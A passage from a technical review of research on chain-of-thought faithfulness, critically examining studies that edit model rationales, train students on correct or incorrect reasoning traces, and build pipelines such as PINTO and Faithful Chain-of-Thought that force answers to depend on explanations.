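FRODO's second loss directly trains the model to change its answer when the rationale changes, so the increase in the indirect effect isn't surprising. When Paul and colleagues removed this loss, the effect on StrategyQA fell to 34.6. A model could also do well on this test by copying any answer that the rationale mentions. They found that the ordinary fine-tuned model had learned to do this on multiple-choice questions, because its training rationales often contained the answer. They also report a higher LAS for FRODO than for SCOTT, but their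 formula omits the leakage adjustment, so copying could have contributed to that result too.

Fine-tuning for another purpose can have the opposite effect. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exams, commonsense reading questions or GSM8K. The GSM8K training data included worked solutions, while the other datasets contained only questions and answers. The study then prompted the models to reason and altered the reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps.

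After fine-tuning on one of the medical exams (MedQA) or on the reading questions, Llama generally kept its original answer more often when the researchers cut its reasoning short or replaced the rest with filler. Fine-tuning made little difference to the GPT models. Lobo and colleagues interpret Llama's results as a decline in faithfulness, but the model's reasoning also got worse. In one example, the fine-tuned model kept repeating that the patient had blurry vision and pain and that this was serious. Cutting this text short removes no reasoning, so we wouldn't expect the answer to change.

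Llama's answers changed more often, on average, after paraphrasing, which would not happen if the model had simply begun to ignore its reasoning. The versions trained on GSM8K's worked solutions had better faithfulness results than those trained on the other datasets, possibly because training on reasoning helps, but the tasks also differed. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared three ways of fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo and found mostly small changes in faithfulness. The largest was an increase from 0.40 to 0.49 on LogiQA.

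### When the answer stays the same

An unchanged answer can mean that the model ignored its altered rationale, as is often assumed, or that it noticed the error and corrected it. In the apple problem, the altered rationale contains the sum 5 + 7 = 12. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* distinguishes three responses. The model may write "So she has 8 apples total" as if it had never seen the 7. It may write that the problem says 3, not 7, and recalculate. Or it may continue with 12. The first two responses both end in 8, but only the first suggests that the model bypassed its written reasoning.

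*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) contradicted the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o-based agent, which was prompted to reason, and then let the agent continue. The answer stayed nearly the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but only 20% of mathematics cases. In one case, the agent gave its original answer even after the inserted premise denied that humans cause climate change.

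Khanzadeh calls the reasoning "theater", but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. If the correction is in the text, a reader can see why the answer stayed the same. The results come from only 30 reasoning traces, too few for precise percentages.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) is a much larger test designed to distinguish open corrections from silent ones. For each of 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a subtly flawed line of reasoning leading to a particular wrong answer. Han and colleagues inserted this reasoning at the start of a model's own, let the model continue, and compared the result with the model's normal response to the same problem. They tested 12 open reasoning models.

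A pair of responses passes if both are consistent and the insertion changes the position the model reaches in its own reasoning or its final answer. A response is consistent if its reasoning and answer agree, or if the text identifies the reason for a change of position. The researchers used only cases in which the flawed reasoning opposed the model's normal position, about 73% of the total.

Overall, 49.7% of cases failed, most often because the model's response was inconsistent after the insertion. For example, its reasoning might support the wrong answer while its final answer was correct, with no explanation for the switch. This is good evidence that the written reasoning doesn't fully explain the answer.

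However, the 49.7% also includes some of the models' better behavior. If a model points out the flaw and returns to its normal answer, its response is consistent, but it fails the formula's second requirement because its position hasn't changed. Han and colleagues report that this requirement caused fewer failures than inconsistency did, so such corrections probably don't explain most of the total.

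Scores ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. The larger Qwen3 model did better than the 8-billion-parameter version (42.0%), but the larger gpt-oss model (27.5%) did worse than the smaller one (32.1%). Scores averaged 24.2% on code and 28.1% on mathematics, compared with 70.2% on legal questions. In mathematics and code, a model usually has to fix an error to finish the problem, so it has more opportunity to fix errors silently.

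How developers trained a model also seemed to matter. The table compares versions of two 7-billion-parameter models. The fine-tuning was part of general training and did not specifically use human rationales like those in e-SNLI.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

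Han and colleagues think reinforcement learning lowers the score because it rewards correct answers and proper formatting but not consistency between reasoning and answer. This is plausible, but a MiMo model trained with reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning scored 58.7%, almost the same as the base model. Reinforcement learning may also lower the score by making models better at catching errors, since both silent and open corrections reduce it.

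Redundancy is another reason an answer may not change. If the first two steps of a rationale already establish the answer, an error in the fourth step may make no difference. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how the effect of an error varies with its position. The researchers corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured the model's remaining preference for the correct answer. This preference, LD, is the score of the correct answer's first token minus that of its strongest competitor, adjusted for the typical spread of the model's scores. The measure is

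NLDD = 100 · (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|

NLDD is 75 if corrupting the reasoning lowers the model's preference for the correct answer from 4 to 1, and negative if it strengthens that preference. Ye and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 100 examples per task and included only cases the model had answered correctly.

On GSM8K, the average NLDD was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, the scores were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5 in the same order, although all three models answered at least 99% of the puzzles correctly. Ye and colleagues describe Gemma's reasoning on the puzzles as disconnected from its answers. But the negative score shows that altering the text affected Gemma's confidence, though in an unexpected direction.

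These scores combine two effects, because the researchers both corrupted a step and removed all the later ones. On an arithmetic problem, deleting the final calculation could lower the model's confidence even if the corrupted step had no effect. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a low score may mean only that the earlier steps were sufficient. Cutting the reasoning at the same place without adding an error would help separate the two effects.

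They also claim that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning and that models could safely omit the steps after that. Their results don't support a consistent pattern. Across three models and three tasks, the peak varied from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16, and only three of the nine peaks fell between 70% and 85%.

### When the answer changes

A changed answer is better evidence that a rationale matters, but the edit itself may have caused the change. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) warns that altering numbers or operators may disrupt a model's reasoning process as well as the content of one step. The altered text may also be unlike anything the model would have written. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) studies a separate question, whether models notice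 such edits, by asking them to locate the altered part.

Even when the new answer matches the altered rationale, the model may only have copied a word from it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) considers this possibility for a model that reasons before choosing how to move. The researchers replaced its reasoning with a fixed text, and separately with plausible but wrong reasoning. Performance dropped by a similar amount in both cases, which they take as proof that the model follows the conclusion rather than just copying phrases such as "turn right". However, they could only partly apply the second change to a task whose reasoning contained fewer direction words. This suggests that the wrong reasoning contained changed direction words, which the model could have copied.

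*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared editing the text with changing the model's internal state. The researchers gave Qwen3 models facts about invented names, so the models could not have memorized the answers. They prompted the models to follow a chain of two to six links and write down the name they reached at each step.

In the text test, the researchers replaced the name at one step with another and let the model continue. The list also contained facts about the replacement, so they knew what the final answer should be if the model used it. In the internal test, they used activation patching, leaving the written name unchanged but replacing the model's internal state at that position with the state from a run in which the step had led to the other name. Both tests counted only changes to the predicted answer.

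In Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's tests of the 4-billion-parameter model, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for patching the eighth of its 36 layers and 11.3% for patching random positions. In matched cases, 111 changed only after text editing and 14 changed only after patching. The gap between text editing and layer patching was 20.2 points for chains of two links and 6.6 points for chains of six. The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps, especially on easy problems.

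This conclusion is less certain than it looks from the statistics, because patching can underestimate the effect. The original name was still in the text, so the model could use information about it from earlier layers. Even patching the original fact in the prompt, which should have a very large effect, produced the predicted answer in only 83% of cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also object that a model may change its answer because it rereads the altered text. But rereading is how the text would cause the answer, so the objection is weak if the question is whether the text can do that. It is stronger if the question is whether the model would have relied on the text without the edit, because a model might normally work out the answer internally and turn to the written steps only when they conflict with that answer.

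The smaller Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, depended less on its written steps. Patching gave the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases, and the rate fell from 68.4% with two links to 29.7% with six. Lanham and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the larger model usually relying less on its reasoning. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A larger model can often answer a school science question from memory, but it has to work through a chain of invented names.

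Even a perfectly natural edit that always changes the answer would not show that a rationale is complete. Suppose a professor's opinion in the prompt leads the model to write a rationale for X that never mentions the professor, and the rationale leads it to answer X. Changing the rationale would change the answer, and mediation analysis could attribute the opinion's entire effect to the rationale. The same chain of thought can therefore fail a cue test and pass an intervention test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied its filler test to the chains of thought that had failed a cue test. If the answer changes in such a case, the reasoning helped produce the answer, but a reader still doesn't know what led the model to reason that way.

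## Does learning from explanations depend on what they say?

Researchers can also change the rationales a student model is trained on, instead of editing the ones it writes when it answers. If the student gains as much from wrong rationales as from right ones, the stated reasoning may not be what produces the gain.

Three properties are easy to confuse in these experiments: whether a trace (a step-by-step rationale) is correct, whether training on it makes a model more accurate, and whether the trained model's answer depends on the trace it writes for itself. Only the third bears directly on whether a rationale causes an answer, and an answer can depend on an incorrect trace. In the apple problem, a model that writes "5 + 7 = 12" and answers 12 because of that sum has followed an incorrect trace faithfully. Another model could write the correct sum but get its answer straight from the question,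 in which case the trace had no effect on the answer.

### Right answers with wrong reasons

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned two small models on three question-answering datasets. CoTemp asks about events that overlap in time, MARCO contains real search queries with long passages, and bAbI tests simple reading comprehension. A program wrote the traces, each of which named the type of question and then the relevant fact from the passage. For the incorrect traces, it chose a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

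| Model and training data | CoTemp | MARCO | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, answers only | 60.3 | 3.4 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, correct traces | 52.9 | 26.3 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, incorrect traces | 63.9 | 20.3 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, answers only | 44.7 | 33.4 | 96.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, correct traces | 39.6 | 33.7 | 94.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, incorrect traces | 45.6 | 28.9 | 86.2 |

Incorrect traces gave the best results on CoTemp, correct traces on MARCO, and answers alone on bAbI. Some of these margins are tiny, such as Llama's advantage from correct traces on MARCO, which is 3 questions out of 1,000. A larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, did better on CoTemp with correct traces (82.0%) than with incorrect ones (79.3%). The results are good evidence that correct traces don't reliably help more than incorrect ones, but not that incorrect traces are better.

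The incorrect traces may also have taught fewer errors than their name suggests. On CoTemp, the small models trained on them still named the right fact 57% and 74% of the time. On bAbI, by contrast, these models never named the right facts, yet Qwen answered 95.2% of the questions correctly.

In such cases the answer can hardly follow from the stated facts. One CoTemp question asks where a man worked while he was also employed at a university from 1965 to 1966. Llama, trained on incorrect traces, cited a job he held in February 1959 and then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". But this training rewards the mismatch, because a model has to learn not to follow a wrong trace in order to predict the right answer after it. The result therefore doesn't show whether a model trained on correct traces would ignore them too.

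Bhambri and colleagues also checked whether models trained on incorrect traces were more likely to answer correctly when their traces were correct. They found no significant association and concluded that the two were independent. That conclusion is too strong, because a test can miss a real association. The answer could also depend on the trace in a way this comparison wouldn't detect, for example if a model learned to rule out whichever fact it had just named.

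### Traces from a different problem

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 from scratch on synthetic word problems. Each problem specifies exactly which quantities depend on which others, so a program can check every step of a trace. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the tests also included harder ones. The researchers left the answers correct but shuffled parts of some traces, or replaced each trace with one from an unrelated problem.

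| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 (harder than in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |

With traces from other problems, the models still correctly answered nearly every problem of up to four operations. The quantities in those traces belonged to different problems, so the models must have worked out the answers from the question without using them. This failed on long problems, where accuracy fell almost to the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. This fits the evidence from edited rationales, where models relied on written steps mainly when they couldn't answer without them.

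No trace from the models trained with 10% shuffling passed the checker, although the models' accuracy barely changed. These traces may still have been useful, because a lightly scrambled derivation keeps most of its information, and accuracy dropped when the researchers scrambled more of it.

Even models trained only on valid traces sometimes wrote invalid ones. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, and more than half of these traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities. For instance, a trace might add the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of glands in a manatee when both are 21. This is a bad derivation, but it could be an accurate record of what the model did. Puduppully and colleagues say that they did not measure faithfulness.

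### Wrong reasoning that leads to wrong answers

Training on a wrong trace paired with the answer it leads to is different, because the student can learn to follow the trace. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 solutions from Qwen3-4B for each of 3,000 mathematics problems. For each of several models, they fine-tuned one copy on the 22,222 solutions with correct final answers and another on the 25,778 with incorrect ones.

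On five mathematics benchmarks, students trained on the incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on the correct ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the original model. On tests of general knowledge, science and coding, the averages for the two groups usually differed by about a point. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on its training problems after learning from incorrect solutions to them, compared with 23.3 points after learning from correct ones.

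Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and continuing step by step, and apply it to knowledge they already have. They also trained larger models on a few hundred problems that those models could already solve at least seven times out of eight. Accuracy on other problems rose about as much as it did after training on 3,000 random problems, so most of the gain probably didn't come from learning new facts.

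However, "incorrect" here means only that the final answer was wrong. A solution with nine valid steps and one mistake can be in the incorrect set, so a student could still learn a lot of valid reasoning from it. Because solutions were sorted by final answer, the incorrect set probably also had more of the hard problems, and it was 16% larger. Both differences could have helped the students trained on it. The experiment tests whether final-answer correctness matters for training. It doesn't show whether the students' answers depend on what they write.

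Related studies suggest that a trace's source and form can matter more than its conclusion. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), some student models learned more from a stronger model's traces with wrong final answers than from human-written data. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that deleting mistaken approaches and steps from long traces slightly lowered student models' performance, possibly because a mistake followed by a correction shows a student how to recover.

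### Correct traces that teach very little

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence that the content of a rationale matters, although the results above might suggest otherwise. The researchers wanted to stop competitors from copying a model (the teacher) by training on its outputs, so they had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning in obscure technical language while preserving the final answer. They then fine-tuned student models on the rewritten reasoning. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

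| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Ma and colleagues found that the rewritten traces were almost useless for teaching, though their final answers were no less accurate. The rewriting model fixed some of the teacher's mistakes, which raised the accuracy of the teacher's answers by about 3% on GSM8K. On a harder set of problems, another model rated the coherence of the rewritten solutions at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for the originals. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that wrong traces could be useful for training.

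Obscure vocabulary may not fully account for the result. When the researchers asked the teacher to solve the problems in such language from the start, students did nearly as well as with ordinary traces. The teacher may have largely ignored the instruction, or the rewriting may have removed intermediate steps that students needed, which an overall coherence rating might not reveal.

Other ways of damaging the structure of a trace also hurt learning. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps reduced accuracy far more than changing the content within steps. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) moved each partial conclusion ahead of the reasoning for it. People can still follow such a trace, but a student learns to state each conclusion before reasoning toward it. However,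 Ma and colleagues describe the effect of this method on students as limited.

Traces that people find easy to read are not always the best for training either. In a separate experiment on CoTemp, Bhambri and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's long traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. They also asked 100 people to rate traces, 25 for each type. R1's traces averaged 3.31 out of 5 for helping readers understand the model's conclusion, while the short program-written traces averaged 4.86.

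### The order of answer and rationale

A rationale can change a student model's weights during training, and it can change the model's answer when the model writes a rationale of its own. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) separated these effects by shuffling the words of each training rationale and placing it either before or after the answer.

GPT-2 students that wrote a shuffled rationale before answering scored between 33% and 42% on three datasets. Those that answered first scored about 70% on all three, and shuffling had almost no effect on their scores.

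This is some evidence that what an explain-first model writes affects its answer, although the study varied the training data rather than editing individual rationales. The predict-first students gained from training on rationales even when the rationales were incoherent.

### Reinforcement learning after bad examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions and then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested whether errors learned from the worked solutions persist after this second stage. They trained OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions, corrupting the reasoning trace, the final answer or both in 10% to 100% of them.

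After fine-tuning alone, average accuracy fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was corrupted. This fall cannot be attributed to bad reasoning, because two-thirds of the corrupted setups also taught wrong final answers. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption, almost the same as after clean data.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on eight three-line examples of false addition, such as one in which 655 + 115 equals 26. After reinforcement learning, it scored 69.3%, compared with 35.0% for reinforcement learning with no examples. Eight examples with correct sums led to a score of 60.9%. The model is unlikely to learn more from false sums than from true ones, so the difference between 69.3% and 60.9% is probably noise. But both scores are far above 35.0%, and the eight examples could have taught the model little except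 a format for writing out steps.

Misra and colleagues conclude that models learn the form of reasoning from fine-tuning and its substance from reinforcement learning. This seems right for their setup, though they studied only one small model and one dataset. They measured accuracy, so it remains unknown whether the model's answers depend on the steps it learned to write.

### Better answers and worse steps in medicine

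A student's reasoning traces can also become less accurate even when its teacher's are mostly sound. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. When they took the most common of 64 sampled answers to each of 1,273 test questions, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged individual reasoning steps for factual errors. The error rate rose from 30.6% before fine-tuning to 50.3% after it, while the teacher's rate was 17.3%.

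Harder questions do not explain the increase. On the 784 questions that both versions of the student answered correctly in the audited trace, step errors still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so keeping only traces with correct answers would not remove the problem. The absolute rates depend on the judge, but every judge the researchers tried found more errors after distillation. A clinician who checked 150 steps without knowing their source also flagged errors in 40.7% of the distilled model's steps, compared with 27.4% of the original's.

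The accuracy gain came mostly from questions the student could nearly answer before distillation. Of the 159 questions that distillation corrected, 123 had the right answer as the original model's second most common choice. A small shift in preference was enough to correct these, even if the student didn't know the many medical facts that a good explanation would cite. The student apparently picked up its teacher's writing style but not all of its knowledge.

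The effect varied with the task and the student model. Step errors rose less on GSM8K, from 6.7% to 11.3%, and did not rise on school science questions. For Mistral-7B, a weaker student, distillation on the medical questions improved both the answers and the steps. Jiang and colleagues argue that the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student is good enough to imitate an expert's style.

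Their audit measured whether the steps were true, and they state that it did not measure causal faithfulness. Another test bears on whether the answer depends on the steps. They cut off each trace at successive points and measured the probability of the answer the model would eventually give. Before any reasoning, this probability averaged 0.75 in the original model and 0.64 in the distilled one. The distilled model also settled on its answer slightly later. These results are evidence against the idea that distillation taught the model to choose an answer first and then add reasoning to support it.

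But 0.64 is far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four choices, so the distilled model often favored its answer from the start. The test also left the false steps unchanged. Correcting them would help show whether the model relied on medical errors it stated openly.

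## Do pipelines that must use the explanation keep the accuracy?

Developers can build a system in which the answer must depend on the rationale, instead of testing whether it does. They have one model write the rationale and a second model answer from it without seeing the question. The second model may then lack information it needs to answer well.

### From selected words to free text

The design comes from tasks in which the input already contains the evidence. Wiegreffe and colleagues cite a 2016 system by Lei and colleagues, which selected words from beer reviews and made predictions from those words alone. FRESH, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains two models separately, so the model that selects the words gets no feedback from the one that predicts.

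These extractive pipelines rely on the sufficiency assumption, that the rationale contains enough information to answer without the rest of the input. This is reasonable for a film review, where "the acting was terrible" may be all a reader needs. On some tasks of this kind, people can also answer accurately from the selected words alone.

Selecting words from the question as the rationale is less reasonable for commonsense questions, because the missing knowledge isn't in the question. For example, a question about eating a hamburger with friends doesn't state that this usually means a good time. Researchers therefore turned to free-text rationales, but many of their pipelines, including Rajani and colleagues' CAGE, let the second model see the question again. Latcinnik and Berant (2020) also kept the question but limited the second model's complexity to make it more likely to rely on the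 rationale.

NILE (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) has a separate explanation generator for each possible label. Given a sentence pair, the generators produce one explanation supporting entailment, one supporting contradiction and one supporting neutral. Another model then predicts the label from the sentence pair and these explanations. This design is meant to keep the generators from choosing a label before they write.

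### What the design guarantees

Let x be the question, r the rationale and y the answer. If the second model sees only the rationale, then

P(y | x, r) = P(y | r)

Once the rationale is fixed, changing the question cannot change the probability of any answer. This holds for every input, so researchers don't need to test it by editing rationales and measuring the effect. Multiple-choice tasks are usually a small exception, because the second model also has to see the choices and could favor one that sounds likely regardless of what the rationale says.

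The equation does not cover how the first model arrived at r. If that model writes "A man cannot sleep and play the guitar at the same time" whenever the input contains the word "sleeping", the rationale causes the answer "contradiction" but does not reveal the cue that produced the rationale. Extractive pipelines have the same gap, since a selector could classify a review as negative because of the brewery's name and then select the word "bland".

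Nor does the equation guarantee that the second model follows the argument as a person would, rather than responding to a stock phrase.

### Two ways to lose accuracy

Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much the restriction lowers accuracy when T5-Base models learn from human rationales. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for different inputs to the answering model.

| Input to the answering model | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
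|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Human rationale only | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Human rationale and question | 98.72 | 90.42 | 80.84 |
| Pipeline's own rationale only | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Self-rationalizing model's rationale only | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |

The pipeline scored lower than a model that only answered the question, by 1.8 points on e-SNLI and about 16 points on each version of CoS-E. It also had twice as many parameters because it used two T5 models. Camburu and colleagues' earlier recurrent pipeline had a similarly small loss on e-SNLI, 2.25 points relative to their single model.

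Some of the loss occurs because even human rationales are insufficient on their own. Adding the question to a human rationale raised accuracy by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on v1.11. The e-SNLI gain was probably small because workers were told to write self-contained explanations. CoS-E rationales were meant to accompany a question. For example, if a rationale says that ducks like water, the right choice depends on whether the question asks where to find a duck or where not to look for one.

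But the nature of the task may not account for all 12 points on v1.11. The rationales in that version average only 7 tokens, compared with nearly 13 in v1.0, and many are noisy. Longer and more careful rationales might have been sufficient more often.

The larger loss comes from replacing human rationales with generated ones. Accuracy when predicting from the rationale alone fell by 8.56 points on e-SNLI, 31.37 on CoS-E v1.0 and 23.18 on v1.11. These figures exaggerate how badly the first model writes, because the human annotators knew the correct answer and the model did not. Even a model that wrote as clearly as a person would often argue for the wrong answer.

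To account for this roughly, suppose that the first model picks an answer as accurately as the question-only T5 does, and that the second recovers the intended answer as often as it does from human rationales. Multiplying the two rates gives about 89% on e-SNLI, 59% on CoS-E v1.0 and 42% on v1.11. The pipeline's actual accuracies were 89%, 53% and 45%. It therefore performed about as well as a pipeline in which the first model chooses an answer and the second tries to infer it from the rationale. This doesn't prove that the models worked that way, but the accuracy figures give no reason to think the rationale added anything to the decision.

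The last row of the table suggests the same thing. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the same answering model rationales from a predict-first model, which had learned the labels as well as the explanations. Accuracy was 1.4 points higher on e-SNLI than with the pipeline's own rationales, and about 8 points higher on both versions of CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a rationale should depend on the predicted label as well as the input. They imagine a dataset that labels the same sentences for several tasks, such as word meaning and coreference. A model that sees only the sentence would write the same rationale for every task.

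Knowing the label does help, but this creates a problem for the design. The most useful rationales came from a model that had already chosen its answer, so training a pipeline for accuracy could lead the first model to choose an answer early and pass it on.

### PINTO

Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PINTO*, tried to get the benefit of rationales while still showing the question to the model that answers it. They prompted their first model, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), with seven examples for each dataset and did not fine-tune it. Like NILE, it writes a rationale for every answer choice without being told which is correct. They expect it to produce accurate knowledge only for the correct choice, because true facts that support a wrong answer should be hard to find.

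The second model is a T5-Base. It receives the question q, all the choices A and the rationale rᵢ for choice aᵢ, and scores that choice by the average log-probability of its tokens:

ρᵢ = (1/|aᵢ|) · Σ log P(tⱼ | earlier tokens of aᵢ, q, A, rᵢ), summed over the tokens tⱼ of aᵢ

Exponentiating the scores and dividing each by their sum gives a probability P(aᵢ | q, A, R) for each choice, where R is the full set of rationales. The ordinary training loss is

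L_std = −Σ Q(aᵢ) log P(aᵢ | q, A, R), summed over the choices

where Q is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others. Wang and colleagues add a second loss to make T5 less confident when the rationales are damaged:

L_reg = −Σ Q′(aᵢ) log P(aᵢ | q, A, R′), with Q′ = (1 − ε)·Q + ε·U

Here R′ is the damaged set of rationales, U gives every choice the same probability, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. The damage, chosen at random, either stops T5 from attending to the rationale at all or replaces 30% of the rationale with random tokens.

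Suppose there are five choices and ε is 0.2. The target probability for the correct choice is 1 when the rationale is intact. When the rationale is damaged, the target drops to 0.84, and each wrong choice gets 0.04. The loss therefore still trains T5 to pick the correct answer through the direct path, without seeing the rationale, but with less confidence.

The table shows accuracy, with LAS in parentheses. Both students are T5-Base models trained by distillation on rationales from a prompted GPT-NeoX. Wang and colleagues built their own version of NILE, in which a 3-billion-parameter T5 fine-tuned on human rationales generates the rationales. Standard training is PINTO without the second loss.

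| Method | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 58.68 | 58.12 | 55.85 | 35.58 |
| Explain-first student | 51.97 (11.30) | 50.20 (1.29) | 48.90 (13.76) | 33.34 (31.82) |
| Predict-first student | 55.77 (6.86) | 54.61 (−2.68) | 50.25 (12.30) | 34.53 (18.48) |
| NILE | 57.60 (18.23) | 57.31 (2.17) | – | – |
| Standard training | 59.48 (18.75) | 57.11 (1.50) | 56.65 (17.03) | 37.50 (37.91) |
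| PINTO | 61.67 (24.22) | 60.87 (3.35) | 58.85 (18.02) | 37.82 (38.98) |

PINTO was the most accurate of these methods on all four datasets, beating T5 without rationales by 2 to 3 points. It also did better when trained on one dataset and tested on another, gaining 0.9 to 3.1 points in five such pairings. Most of the improvement depended on the second loss. Adding GPT-NeoX's rationales with standard training raised accuracy by less than a point on two datasets and lowered it on StrategyQA.

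The students are a weak comparison. Their teacher answered only 38.41% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly when prompted to reason first, so many of the rationales they learned from probably supported wrong answers. PINTO also has to run the 20-billion-parameter model once for each answer choice, while the students run without it. A much larger prompted model, GPT-3, had reached 73.50% on CommonsenseQA, far above any of these systems.

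The LAS scores suggest that PINTO's rationales are good predictors of its answers on CommonsenseQA. But Wang and colleagues do not mention the two leakage groups when they describe the measure, so their scores may not be comparable with the original LAS scores.

In another experiment, they tested more directly whether T5 used the rationales. They paired each set of answer choices with a random question, had GPT-NeoX write rationales for the mismatched question, and gave these to the trained T5. PINTO lost 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.35 with standard training.

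PINTO's answers therefore depended on the rationales only slightly more than the answers of the model with standard training did. Without the relevant rationales, PINTO's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 2.62 points, from 61.67% to 59.05%, still slightly higher than T5 achieved without rationales. This drop removed nearly all of PINTO's advantage on that dataset, so the relevant rationales do seem to produce the advantage. But most of its correct answers must have come from the question and choices.

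The test could also understate the dependence. The mismatched rationales still supported the original choices and may have contained useful facts about them. And if some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, the drop in accuracy would not reflect many of the changes. Counting changed answers would give a better estimate. Even so, T5 also receives the question, so PINTO does not have the guarantee of a strict pipeline.

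### Replacing the second model with a program

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to translate each question into code. An ordinary program, which they call a solver, then ran the code to get the answer. For a problem in which 3 cars are in a parking lot and 2 more arrive, the model divides the question into smaller ones and writes Python code for each, and the Python interpreter does the addition.

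Unlike T5, the interpreter cannot misinterpret its input or base its answer on a telltale phrase. With OpenAI's Codex as the language model, the method was more accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on 9 of 10 datasets. The relative gains were 6.3% on math word problems, 3.4% on planning, 5.5% on questions requiring several facts, and 21.4% on inferring family relationships. With GPT-4, accuracy was at least 95% on six datasets.

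Lyu and colleagues see this as evidence of a synergy between faithfulness and accuracy. A simpler explanation is that solvers are very good at steps that language models of the time often got wrong, such as arithmetic and combining several family relationships. A pipeline that passes a paragraph of English to another language model would not have this advantage.

The guarantee also covers only part of the text, because the model writes comments in English alongside its code and the interpreter runs only the code. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments and code to agree. A comment could therefore say that 2 cars arrive while the code adds 3. The comments are the part most like a free-text rationale, and they have no effect on the answer once the code is written.

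For factual questions, the language model may supply the decisive information itself. When asked whether a pear would sink in water, it writes down the densities of a pear and of water, and the solver compares the two numbers. The answer is guaranteed to come from that comparison, but a model that had already reached "no" internally could write whatever density makes a pear float. Lyu and colleagues do not claim that the translation stage is interpretable.

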